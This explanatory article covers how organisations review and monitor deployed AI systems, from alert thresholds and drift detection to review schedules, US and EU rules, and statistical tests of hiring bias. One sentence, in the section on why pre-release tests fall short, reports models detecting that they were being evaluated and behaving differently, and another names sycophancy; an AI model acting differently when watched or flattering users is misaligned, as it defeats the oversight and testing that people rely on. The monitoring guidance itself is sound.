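# Bias, performance and harmful-output reviews of deployed AI systems, and how alert thresholds are set

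## What reviews and monitoring are, and how they fit together

An organisation that deploys an AI system has two ways to check whether the system still does what it should. In a *recurring review*, named people examine the system on a schedule, or after an event such as a complaint or a new version, and record a decision. In *production monitoring*, software measures the system continuously or at regular intervals while people are using it.

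A company might use software that scores job applicants and passes the best of them to a recruiter. Once a year, an analyst counts how many applicants from each group got through. Suppose 300 of 1,000 men did (30%) and 180 of 800 women (22.5%). A group's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group, here 0.75 for women. The exercise becomes a review when someone decides whether the gap has a defensible explanation and whether the software stays in use, and records that decision. The company will also want to know whether the people it hired turned out to be good at the job. The correct answer or true outcome for a case is its *label*. In hiring, a label comes months late or never, since nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have performed.

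A chatbot that sends a million replies a day needs something faster. Every night a program draws 10,000 replies at random and passes them to a *grader*, a classifier or language model that judges outputs against a written policy. If the grader marks 10 of them as harmful, the *prevalence* of harmful replies, their share of the total, is 0.1%. Prevalence and the impact ratio are both *metrics*, numbers computed repeatedly from a system's inputs, outputs or outcomes. To interpret each night's figure, the chatbot's team needs a *baseline*, the period or dataset it compares current values with, and a *threshold*, the value at which software raises an alert or someone has to act. An *alert* is a notice sent to a person or program when a metric crosses its threshold.

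Most of these methods are older than modern AI. Thresholds come from industrial quality control. In the 1920s Walter Shewhart, who worked for the Bell telephone companies, plotted factory measurements between two limits and treated a point outside them as a reason to investigate. Banks developed model validation, the critical checking of a model against real outcomes, and the current US guidance on it is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The impact ratio comes from employment discrimination testing, and in the United States from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. Those guidelines are now in dispute. The Justice Department concluded in an opinion of 9 June 2026 that they were unlawful, and OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to them from its regulations. Software reliability engineering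 contributed the on-call engineer and the quick return to an earlier version. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces automated quality checks through DevOps, a movement to join software development with operations that was taking shape by 2008, to its later counterpart for machine learning. The report adds that these tools cover only a small part of what advanced AI systems need.

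### Why tests before release are not enough

Developers test systems before release, but the conditions those tests sampled change over time. *Drift* is a change over time in the data a system receives, or in the relation between its inputs and the correct outputs. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, calls the first feature drift and the second concept drift. Feature drift occurs when, for example, a company opens an office abroad and its software starts to receive CVs from universities it has never scored. Concept drift occurs when the job itself changes, so that a CV which used to point to a good hire no longer does. The inputs may look exactly as before, so only labels can show whether concept drift has occurred. Only two of the 94 sources monitor it.

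Many teams therefore watch the outputs as well. If the hiring software used to advance a quarter of applicants and now advances 40%, that is prediction drift, which teams can measure without labels. It is only weak evidence that the software has become worse, because the applicants may have become better.

Ordinary software often fails visibly, with a crash or an error message. A machine learning system can keep returning technically valid answers while its accuracy or fairness declines, and the usual measurements of speed and availability won't show the decline.

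Users also behave differently from testers. A tester works through a prepared list of prompts in a controlled setting, while users bring long conversations and problems that are not on the list, and some try to get round the rules. One participant in the workshops behind the NIST report pointed out that the stakes change if the users turn out to be children or doctors. Recent models may also behave differently in tests than in service, since Rao and colleagues cite cases in which models detected that they were being evaluated.

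A test can also miss a rare fault by chance, because a language model can give different replies to the same prompt. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a rare fault is absent. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 replies. A test of 5,000 prompts has about a 5% chance of showing the fault at least once. If the chatbot gives a million replies a day in service, about ten of them will contain dangerous advice.

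### What organisations monitor

Rao and colleagues sort the things worth monitoring into six categories:

- Functionality: whether the system still works as intended.
- Operational: whether its infrastructure provides a consistent service.
- Human factors: whether people get high-quality outputs from a system that is transparent to them.
- Security: where the system is open to attack and misuse.
- Compliance: whether it follows the relevant laws, standards and guidelines.
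- Large-scale impacts: whether its wide downstream effects are good for people.

Performance and drift fit under functionality. Bias has no category of its own. It fits best under large-scale impacts, where a workshop participant asked how to tell whether certain groups suffer more than their share of harmful events, though a legally required bias test would also count as compliance. Harmful outputs span more categories. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of the truth, comes under human factors. Misuse comes under security, and breaches of a provider's terms of service, including the generation of child sexual abuse material, come under compliance.

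The report acknowledges that its categories overlap. If a company assigned each category to a separate team, three teams could each be responsible for part of the harmful-output problem, with no team responsible for all of it. The list in Naveed and colleagues is easier to use for bias and harmful outputs because it treats fairness and safety as separate properties to monitor, alongside predictive performance.

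How NIST chose the six categories explains some of this. Staff at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation drafted a set of categories from 23 papers and had three language models propose groupings from the abstracts. In April and May 2025 they held three workshops, with 33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 attendees from a larger consortium. At the largest, attendees suggested their own categories before they saw the draft. The reading list grew to 87 papers, with a cut-off in June 2025, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme. The categories therefore reflect what practitioners and researchers were discussing in the first half of 2025. Nobody has tested whether an organisation that uses them catches more problems.

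### One alert, from definition to response

Naveed and colleagues divide monitoring into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. The sequence describes how the parts connect, but there is little evidence of how well they work in practice. Only nine of the 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool evaluated it in live production. An invented alert about the chatbot shows what happens at each stage.

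*Define.* Some weeks before anything goes wrong, the team picks its metric, the prevalence of replies that give dangerous advice about medication. The baseline is the average of the previous 30 days, 10 such replies in a nightly sample of 10,000. The team sets the alert threshold at 20, so a night with 18 bad replies raises no alert, though it would have with a threshold of 15. In this stage, the team also sets any fixed rules that data or outputs must satisfy, such as a rule that an applicant's record must contain a date of application. People do most of this by hand, with some help from software on baselines and thresholds.

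At the observation stage, software stores the chatbot's requests and replies, along with the time, language and model version. Nobody has evaluated these records yet. A log can show that something changed without showing whether the change did any harm.

*Detect.* At six on Tuesday evening the company updates the chatbot. The grader counts 14 bad replies in Tuesday's sample, which is within the normal range, and 31 in Wednesday's. Comparing a count with a threshold is the simplest form of detection. Other methods include statistical tests of recent data against the baseline and checks for problems within particular groups of users. Most of these methods run automatically.

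Any such check has a *false alarm rate* and a *detection delay*. The false alarm rate is how often an alert goes out when nothing has gone wrong. If the chatbot's true rate had stayed at 10 in 10,000, the count would still have reached 20 or more by chance on about one night in 290. With a threshold of 15, false alarms would occur on about one night in 12. The detection delay is the time between the start of a problem and the first alert about it. Lowering the threshold tends to shorten this delay.

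*Notify.* The nightly job finishes at two on Thursday morning, 32 hours after the update, and an alert goes to the engineer on call. The alert links to its *runbook*, the written instructions for that particular alert. Naveed and colleagues also include dashboards and written reports in this stage, but separate them from alerts because a dashboard only helps if somebody opens it.

*Analyse.* The engineer reads the 31 replies and agrees with the grader on 27 of them. Of those 27, 22 are in Spanish, although Spanish accounts for only a tenth of the traffic. The logs show that Tuesday's update replaced the standing instructions that the chatbot receives before each conversation, and that the Spanish version lacks the paragraph on medication. Real cases are seldom this simple. Locating the cause among many connected components is the difficulty reported most often in the literature, in 31 of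 the 94 sources, and it is still largely manual work.

In the *respond* step, the engineer orders a *rollback*, which replaces the current configuration with the earlier one. Once a translator has supplied the missing paragraph, the company tries again with a *canary release*, serving the new version to 1% of users and watching the metric before releasing it to everyone else. Naveed and colleagues count a step as a response only if it changes the system or sets a change in motion, so reading and closing an alert does not count. Some responses don't need an engineer. For example, a filter called a *guardrail* automatically blocks or masks a forbidden reply.

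### Where the recurring review comes in

Software carried this alert from the grader to the engineer's phone, but people had to decide to count medication advice and to set the threshold at 20. They should make and revisit those choices in a recurring review, because the right settings depend on what the system is for and how much harm a bad reply can do. Naveed and colleagues note that such choices need data scientists and engineers to work with domain experts and managers. That group won't be together when an alert fires at night, so the settings need to be decided beforehand.

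Reviewers also look for problems that the metrics miss. The chatbot's nightly count pools all languages, and it worked on Thursday because Spanish is common. In a language with 1% of the traffic, the same fault would have added about two bad replies to the nightly sample, and the count would probably have stayed below 20 for weeks. The grader also misses some failures, because it checks only for what the written policy describes. Reviewers can find some of these failures by reading replies that the grader passed and by going through user complaints.

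The reviewers then have to judge whether prevalence returned to its baseline after the rollback and has stayed there, and whether 32 hours was an acceptable delay for advice that could injure someone. In this case, they might decide to count each language separately and to require a check of translated instructions before every update. Both decisions would change how the company runs the system, and the first would directly change the define stage.

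The boundary between monitoring and review is not settled. Rao and colleagues define monitoring as any type of measurement after deployment, which includes much of a review's evidence-gathering, and they list the relationship between monitoring and auditing among their open questions. The most useful distinction is probably that monitoring produces numbers and notices, while in a review named people commit to a judgement about them.

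An organisation needs both reviews and monitoring. If an update in February lowered the rate at which the hiring software selects women, a company that relied on a review each December would find out only after ten months of affected decisions. Checking the impact ratio monthly could show a possible drop by spring. But each monthly ratio would be based on far fewer applicants than the annual review, and someone would still have to decide whether the drop was real and what to do about it.

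## How recurring reviews are scheduled, staffed and given authority

The hiring company could review its software more than once a year, but a company with 40 AI systems can't examine all of them closely every month. It has to decide which systems to examine closely, who will review them, and whether the reviewers can stop a system that others in the company want to keep.

### From an inventory to a calendar

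Recurring reviews start with an inventory of every AI system in use. A useful entry lists the system's owner, supplier and current version, the decisions it informs, the people they affect and the date of the last review. The Federal Reserve describes inventories as common practice among banks. It also advises banks to assess their models together, because several may depend on the same data or assumption and fail at the same time.

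Some systems are hard to find because employees use AI services through personal accounts and suppliers add AI features to software the company already owns. Participants in the NIST workshops asked when such a feature becomes too minor to monitor separately, and Rao and colleagues record this as an open question. Listing a feature takes a few minutes, so a cautious company would add it to the inventory and use the ranking to decide how much attention it gets.

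US banks rank their models by *materiality*, which combines exposure (how much the bank's decisions depend on the output) with purpose (how important the use is). A bank can measure exposure by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio a model covers. If it considers a model immaterial, it may do little more than keep the model on the inventory and watch for conditions that would make it material.

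Materiality mostly measures danger to the bank. The regulators define model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences, so a credit model that wrongly turned away a few hundred applicants might rank low if the bank lost little money. The EU's AI Act ranks systems by their use and how that use could affect people's health, safety or rights. The European Commission's official summary, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software and credit scoring among the high-risk uses. The EU approach is the better starting point for bias reviews because the people harmed are usually outside the organisation.

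The rank then fixes the longest time a system may go without a review. Some events should bring the date forward:

- *A new version.* A change to a chatbot's standing instructions or filters counts, as well as a new model. A team that updates its chatbot weekly can't hold a full review each time, so it needs a written rule on which changes get only a short check.
- *A new use.* Managers who bought software to score applicants may start using it to choose whom to promote. The Federal Reserve advises banks to consider further analysis whenever they extend a model beyond its original application.
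- *A complaint.* One credible claim of discrimination or injury could be enough. For lesser matters, the company might wait for five complaints on the same subject within a month.
- *An incident.* This can include a near miss that staff caught in time, or a failure at another company that uses the same product.

A company that buys its AI may not learn of a new version unless its contract requires the supplier to announce one. Several workshop participants were struggling to keep up with vendors, who release new features faster than their customers can check them.

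### Who reviews, and what they may decide

The reviewers need an evidence pack before they meet. For the chatbot, it would contain the versions released since the last review, the metrics with their sample sizes, every alert and what the team did about it, user complaints, and any conditions still open from the last review.

The people who built the system know it best and will usually assemble most of the review pack, which lets them choose what the reviewers see. This can skew the review even if they are honest. Rao and colleagues heard warnings about the streetlight effect, the habit of searching wherever data is easiest to get, and the easiest data to get about the chatbot is the grader's nightly count. Reviewers should therefore sample some of the conversations themselves. They should also decide which results would be acceptable before they see any. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies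 Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026) reports that a draft European standard on bias contains a similar rule requiring companies to fix their error tolerances before testing.

US bank regulators say reviewers should provide *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise to follow how the model works, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed. It's easy to find people with only some of these qualities. A junior analyst from another department may spot a serious flaw but be unable to make anyone act on it. A senior lawyer could have hiring software switched off, but may not be able to tell a real gap between groups from chance variation.

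A reviewer's independence depends partly on pay and reporting lines. If a reviewer's manager has promised the product by a certain date, the reviewer has a reason not to report problems. The Federal Reserve treats misaligned incentives between development and validation groups as a conflict of interest, but considers the rigour of a validation more important than organisational structure. This emphasis should help small firms, few of which can afford a separate review department. They can have two product teams review each other's systems, or hire an outsider for a few days. Banks with internal auditors generally have them check whether reviews are rigorous, not repeat the reviews.

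Developers of the most capable general-purpose models agree to a similar division of labour if they sign the EU's code of practice. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the relevant commitment, which requires providers to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Providers must also give the people responsible adequate staff, money, information and computing power. A reviewer would need computing power, for example, to run 10,000 old conversations through a new model.

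A review should end in one of four decisions:

- Continue.
- Continue with conditions, such as a separate count of harmful replies for each language by 1 March.
- Restrict, for instance by having a recruiter read every CV that the software would reject.
- Withdraw the system.

Reviewers' power to withdraw a system is of little use if nothing can replace it. A company that has laid off the recruiters who used to read CVs can't easily switch off its screening software, so the review pack should describe the fallback and its cost. The company also has to decide in advance what happens when the head of the product disagrees with the reviewers. One workable rule is that the reviewers' decision takes effect at once and only a named executive can overturn it, in writing.

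The review record names the people who made the decision and states their evidence, any dissent and the date of the next review. Each condition needs an owner and a deadline, and missing the deadline should have a consequence, such as an automatic change from "continue" to "restrict". Otherwise the next panel may find the same conditions still open.

### A year's plan for two systems

Suppose the company ranks its hiring software as high-risk and a tool that sorts IT support tickets as low-risk. A wrongly sorted ticket costs someone a few minutes. The plan for the year might look like this:

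| | Hiring software | Ticket sorter |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | An analyst checks selection rates by group and reads complaints | Software counts the tickets that staff had to move |
| March and September | Short check, 3 person-days each | Nothing |
| June | Full review, 15 person-days | Nothing |
| December | Full review, 15 person-days | The owner confirms the use, version and error count in half a day |
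| Who decides | Three people from outside the product team | The owner, who can't change the tool's rank |
| What triggers an extra review | A new version, a new use, an incident or any complaint of discrimination | A new use, or twice the usual number of moved tickets |

Ranking saves a great deal of work. A full review of all 40 systems once a year would take 600 person-days, nearly three people's full-time work. Suppose instead that four systems follow the hiring software's schedule, at 36 days each, ten get a six-day review once a year, and the other 26 get half a day each. The total is 217 days, about one person's working year.

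In August the hiring software's supplier announces a new scoring model that will go live on 1 October. This triggers an extra review, in which the panel has the new model rescore last year's 1,800 applicants. It advances 310 of the 1,000 men and 168 of the 800 women, so the impact ratio for women falls from 0.75 to 0.68. The panel refuses the new version until the supplier has explained the drop. If the supplier retires the old version first, recruiters will go back to reading CVs by hand, and the head of recruitment has two weeks to show that enough recruiters are available. The December review will still go ahead.

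That same month, a manager starts using the ticket sorter's output to see which employees need the most help, and quotes the figures in a performance appraisal. The tool makes no more mistakes than before, so its monthly error count stays normal. But it now affects people's careers, so the company has to rank it again. The AI Act's high-risk uses include tools for managing workers.

### What US rules and ISO/IEC 42001 ask for

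SR 11-7, guidance that bank regulators issued in April 2011, was the main US text on the subject for 15 years. Regulators told banks to review each model at least once a year, and more often if warranted, to check that it was working as intended and that earlier validation was still sufficient. The yearly review could simply confirm the previous validation without repeating it in full. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, cites an earlier notice telling community banks that the guidance did not require annual validation.

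On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which has no yearly minimum. The frequency of monitoring reports depends on the nature of the model, its materiality and the availability of new data or methods. The timing of validation depends on the model's purpose and method, how often and how much it changes, and practical constraints such as limited data. Banks generally validate a model before its first use, but in urgent cases they can start using it without validation if they explain its limitations to the people concerned and consider controls such as limits on its use.

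SR 26-2 is not enforceable, and the agencies won't criticise a bank for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They left out generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy) as too new and fast-changing. A bank therefore has several pages of advice on reviewing its credit-scoring model, but only a footnote covers the chatbot that answers customers' questions about their loans, and it refers the bank to its own general risk management. The OCC said in April that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

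The rules for federal agencies' own use of AI changed in a similar way. Memorandum M-24-10, which the White House budget office issued in March 2024, required a human review of higher-risk systems at least once a year and after significant modifications. M-25-21, which replaced it in April 2025, requires "periodic" human review where feasible, along with continuing monitoring for adverse effects. Agencies must still write an impact assessment for each high-impact system, including a schedule for reassessment, the findings of a reviewer who did not help develop the system, and a formal acceptance of the risk. M-25-21 is firmer than SR 26-2 in one respect, because an agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet the minimum practices unless it has a waiver.

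ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how organisations manage AI, also lets organisations choose how often to carry out reviews. It requires risk assessments, internal audits and management reviews at "planned intervals", and a new risk assessment when something significant changes. The internal auditors must be impartial. Certifying bodies normally visit once a year and renew the certificate every three years, but they certify the management system, so a company can hold a certificate while one of its models performs badly.

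### European duties and their dates

The AI Act places separate duties on providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, who use it. *Article 72*, in the AI Act Service Desk's current text, requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to use the data to judge whether it still meets the Act's requirements. The article sets no interval for reviews, but the effort should be proportionate to the risk. The provider must also write a monitoring plan and keep it with the system's technical documentation.

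Deployers have to monitor a system according to the provider's instructions for use. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk even when used as instructed, the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires them to suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. An employer with no engineers would therefore still need someone with the authority to switch off its hiring software.

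These duties start on different dates. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, including Article 26. These sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Employers and hospitals therefore have no duty under Article 26 yet.

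Article 72's status is less clear. It belongs to Chapter IX, which the legislators did not postpone, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's tracker of technology laws, takes that view for AI in regulated products. But the requirements that providers are meant to check their systems against don't apply yet, and neither do most of the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so it's hard to see what an authority could enforce before December 2027. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

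If a system is on the market before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk rules will apply to it only after a significant change to its design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This gives suppliers a reason to leave flawed older systems unchanged. For example, a company that sells biased hiring software would come under the rules if it redesigned the software to remove the bias.

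Technical standards will fill in much of the detail, and a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management for AI providers, and were still working on the rest.

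The draft bias standard, prEN 18283, was open for public comment in October. According to Napolitano, it would have providers identify the groups at risk, choose and justify a metric for each risk, and document this in a "bias profile". Providers would have to test their data and the system's outputs, but the draft only recommends testing real-world outcomes. That is a weakness for recurring reviews, because real-world outcomes are the only part of the evidence that can't exist before release.

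### Audits by outsiders

Most of the AI Act's listed high-risk uses, including hiring and credit, need no external audit before deployment. Providers assess themselves and can conclude that their system is not high-risk. New York City's bias audit law, by contrast, requires a yearly independent audit of some hiring tools.

Chatbots and other generative systems may also face an outside audit in the EU under the Digital Services Act. The act requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess their systemic risks every year, including illegal content and effects on fundamental rights, and to pay for a yearly independent audit. In the 2026 amendments, the EU made those assessments and audits the starting point for examining any AI system embedded in such a platform. A yearly outside audit could therefore cover a chatbot inside a large social network but would not cover the same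 chatbot on a small company's website.

California may soon have more people qualified to conduct these reviews. In *California creates independent AI auditors, but questions remain*, Belsky (2026) reported in October on two state bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, meant to provide independent oversight of AI in workplaces.

### How often organisations review in practice

The best survey evidence comes from US hospitals, which use predictive models to estimate, for example, which patients are likely to deteriorate. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. Of these hospitals, 65% used predictive models. Among those that did, 61% had evaluated models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had done so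 for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins, and those that built their own models, were more likely to have done these evaluations, so patients at poorer hospitals were more likely to depend on models that nobody had tested locally.

The federal health IT office published higher figures for 2024 in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025). About 82% of hospitals with predictive AI reported evaluating it for accuracy and 74% for bias, while 79% reported some evaluation or monitoring after it went into use. Both sets of figures are self-reported, and a hospital that tested one model once, three years ago, could truthfully report an evaluation. The figures don't show how often hospitals repeat checks, who carries them out, or whether a bad result has ever led a hospital to withdraw a model.

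### Fixed dates or timing by risk

The US texts have moved from a minimum of one review a year towards scheduling reviews according to risk, but there is little direct evidence on which approach works better. Participants in the NIST workshops asked how often reviews should happen and whether events or dates should trigger them, and Rao and colleagues left both questions open.

A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose monitoring misses a certain kind of fault, so that only a full review will find it. If the company reviews the system every *T* years, such a fault lasts *T*/2 years on average before anyone finds it. Let *C* be the cost of a review, *f* the number of new faults a year, and *h* the harm that one fault does per year. The total yearly cost is then

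*C*/*T* + *f* × *h* × *T*/2,

which is lowest when *T* = √(2*C*/(*f* × *h*)).

In an invented example, a review of the hiring software costs $15,000, a new fault appears every two years, and each fault does $240,000 of harm per year, so the best interval between reviews is six months. For the ticket sorter, with the same rate of faults, a $500 review and $2,000 of harm per fault per year, the best interval is one year. The interval shrinks with the square root of the harm, so a system whose faults do four times as much harm needs reviews only twice as often, if everything else is equal.

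This supports timing reviews by risk, but only if the company counts all of the harm. Most of the harm from biased hiring software falls on rejected applicants. If the company bears only a sixteenth of it, through lawsuits and lost talent, the review interval that is best for the company rises from six months to two years. A company could therefore rank its systems honestly by its own costs and still review them far too rarely.

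The workshop participants described a lack of incentives for developers and deployers to worry about harm to other people, and pressure to move fast even in fields where mistakes have serious consequences. Some doubted whether anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring at all. A fixed maximum interval between reviews offers some protection, because a regulator or a board can see that a company has missed a date. It's much harder to show that a company has ranked a system too low. Reviews on fixed dates also catch gradual changes that may never trigger an extra review, such as a slow shift in who applies for jobs.

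Yearly reviews of everything can become a formality. They cost money and need experts who are hard to hire, and one participant complained of waiting months for approval of studies that were exempt from the usual rules on human subjects. A yearly schedule is also of little use for a chatbot that changes every week, because the version under review may be replaced before the panel finishes writing.

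The best arrangement is probably to set each system's review interval by risk, up to a maximum that nobody can extend, and to let events bring a review forward but never delay it. Someone outside the product team should set the risk rank, counting harm to applicants, patients and users. Fixed dates would prompt most reviews of the hiring software, which changes only once or twice a year. Event triggers matter more for the chatbot, but a review that waits for complaints or incidents can start only after someone has noticed a problem.

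## How a bias review compares outcomes between groups

At the company's June and December reviews, the bias check begins with each group's *selection rate*, the share of its members whom the software advanced. The rates were 30% for men and 22.5% for women. Reviewers of most systems that select, score or rank people start with selection rates because they need to know only each person's group and what the system did. Chatbots don't select people, so reviewers check them for bias by sampling and judging their replies.

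When a tool only scores people, reviewers need a cut-off score before they can count how many in each group passed. New York City's bias audit law uses the median, so a group's "scoring rate" is the share of its members who score above the median for the whole sample. Employers often set much higher cut-offs. If a firm interviews only the top 50 of 1,000 applicants, men could fill 45 of those places even though men and women were equally likely to score above the median. Reviewers should use the employer's actual cut-off or, for a ranking, the number of people recruiters usually look at.

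### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The women's impact ratio of 0.75 fails the *four-fifths rule* from the Uniform Guidelines, under which a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of *adverse impact*. A practice has adverse impact when it puts everyone through the same test but selects one group much less often than another. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

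A low ratio is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove discrimination. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the agency, explains that the question under civil rights law is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. A coding test that rejects more women than men might be justified for a programming job, but would be hard to justify for a receptionist's job.

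American employers still have good legal reasons to calculate the ratio, even though the Trump administration opposes liability for adverse impact and ordered agencies in April 2025 to retreat from it. Some states have moved the other way. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), it has been a civil rights violation in Illinois since January 2026 to use AI that has the effect of discriminating in employment decisions. From October 2027, Connecticut courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reported in July that California's regulators consider automated hiring tools to be covered by existing discrimination law.

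The ratio depends on which outcome the reviewer counts. If a bank approves 99% of one group and 98% of another, the impact ratio is 0.99, but the bank refuses members of the second group twice as often. The ratio also covers only one step in a decision process. In hiring, it leaves out women who never applied because the advertisement put them off, and it doesn't show what recruiters did with the applicants the software forwarded or whether the rejected applicants could have done the job.

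### Why a ratio and a significance test can disagree

Suppose an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The impact ratio is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule. But another 200 applicants from the same population would probably have produced a slightly different ratio. To show how much chance could matter, reviewers put a 95% confidence interval around the ratio, usually on a logarithmic scale:

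ln(0.80) ± 1.96 × √(1/40 − 1/100 + 1/50 − 1/100).

Converted back, the interval runs from about 0.59 to 1.09, so the data are compatible with anything from a severe disadvantage for women to a slight advantage.

The usual significance test divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error, the typical size of a difference that chance alone would produce. The overall selection rate here is 0.45, so

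*z* = (0.50 − 0.40) / √(0.45 × 0.55 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 1.4.

By convention, a difference is statistically significant if *z* is at least 1.96, a value that chance would produce in about 5% of samples if the true rates were equal. (The 5% counts gaps in either direction.) The gap in this example is not significant. With 1,000 people in each group and the same rates, it would be overwhelmingly so:

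| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | 95% interval | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.80 | 0.59 to 1.09 | 1.4 |
| 50 of 100 | 39 of 100 | 0.78 | 0.57 to 1.07 | 1.6 |
| 500 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.73 to 0.88 | 4.5 |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,800 of 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.93 to 0.99 | 2.8 |

The ratio measures the size of the gap, and *z* measures how hard the gap is to explain by chance. For a given gap, only *z* grows with the number of applicants. With 100 people in each group, one rejection moves the employer from passing the four-fifths rule to failing it, although *z* barely changes. With 1,000 in each group, the employer passes the rule despite a gap that is almost certainly real. With 10,000, the test detects a difference of two percentage points, which some reviewers would call trivial even though it means 200 fewer women got through.

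The company's ratio of 0.75 has an interval of 0.64 to 0.88 and a *z* of 3.6. The reviewers can be confident that the software selects women less often, but not that the true ratio is below 0.8. The shortfall is more informative, because it shows that 60 more women would have reached a recruiter if women had been selected at the men's rate.

### Small and intersecting groups

Suppose the software selects 500 of the 1,000 applicants in the largest ethnic group and ten of the 30 in a smaller one. The smaller group's impact ratio is 0.67, but the difference is not statistically significant. It would be significant only if the software selected nine or fewer of the 30, a ratio of 0.6 or less. The four-fifths rule errs in the other direction, because even if the software treats both groups identically, the smaller group's ratio will fall below 0.8 by chance about one time in ten.

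Reviewers have to examine combinations of characteristics, because a system might treat Black men and white women well and still reject most Black women. But groups shrink quickly when characteristics are combined. Two sexes and seven racial categories make 14 groups, and with only 1,800 applicants, some might contain fewer than ten people.

New York's law allows auditors to leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined the audits that employers have published under that law and found that auditors often left out the ratios for Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, and for American Indians and Alaska Natives. Omitting a ratio is reasonable when the group is too small for it to be meaningful, but readers can easily assume that a missing ratio means there was no disparity.

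A small group can also distort the other groups' results. If six of eight applicants in one group happen to succeed, its 75% selection rate becomes the standard for all the others. Auditors avoid this by choosing a larger comparison group, but their methods for choosing it vary. In 54% of the New York audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the comparison group has the highest rate.

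Statistical methods can't make up for having too few people in a group. Reviewers can combine several years of data if the software hasn't changed much, and they can read the files of rejected applicants from the smallest groups. If the numbers are still too small, it is better to record "we can't tell" in the review than "no adverse impact".

### What pooled results hide

Too much data of the wrong kind can also mislead reviewers. The best evidence comes from pymetrics, a company that assessed job applicants through online games. For each client, it trained a separate model on how at least 50 current employees played the games, and it tried to remove bias from every model. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications made between December 2018 and December 2022 to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

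Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. No racial group's ratio was below 0.8, which matched the vendor's earlier analysis. Bommasani and colleagues then calculated the ratio separately for each position with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions and against Asian applicants in 5.3%.

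About 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants went to positions with adverse impact against their own group. If the models had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward. The study did not measure how qualified any applicant was, although PYMNTS described these as applications from "qualified" candidates.

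The paper's comparison shows how pooling results across positions can hide gaps between groups. If a model recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, the totals for men and women could still match. Even grouping positions by type of occupation hid the gaps in every category except architecture and engineering.

When a review tests hundreds of positions, some will show adverse impact by chance. Without correcting for this, Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Black applicants in 17.6% of positions. The share fell to 10.6% with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence so that, on average, no more than 5% of the positions it flags are false alarms. For Hispanic applicants, the correction cut the share from 6.1% to 0.8%. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much in law, because a regulator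 can choose which employer to investigate.

The study covers one vendor, and selection by games may differ from selection by CV. It couldn't establish whether the models were good at picking employees, or whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well. Still, it gives reviewers a strong reason to ask for separate results for each position, and to distrust a single figure that combines all of a vendor's clients.

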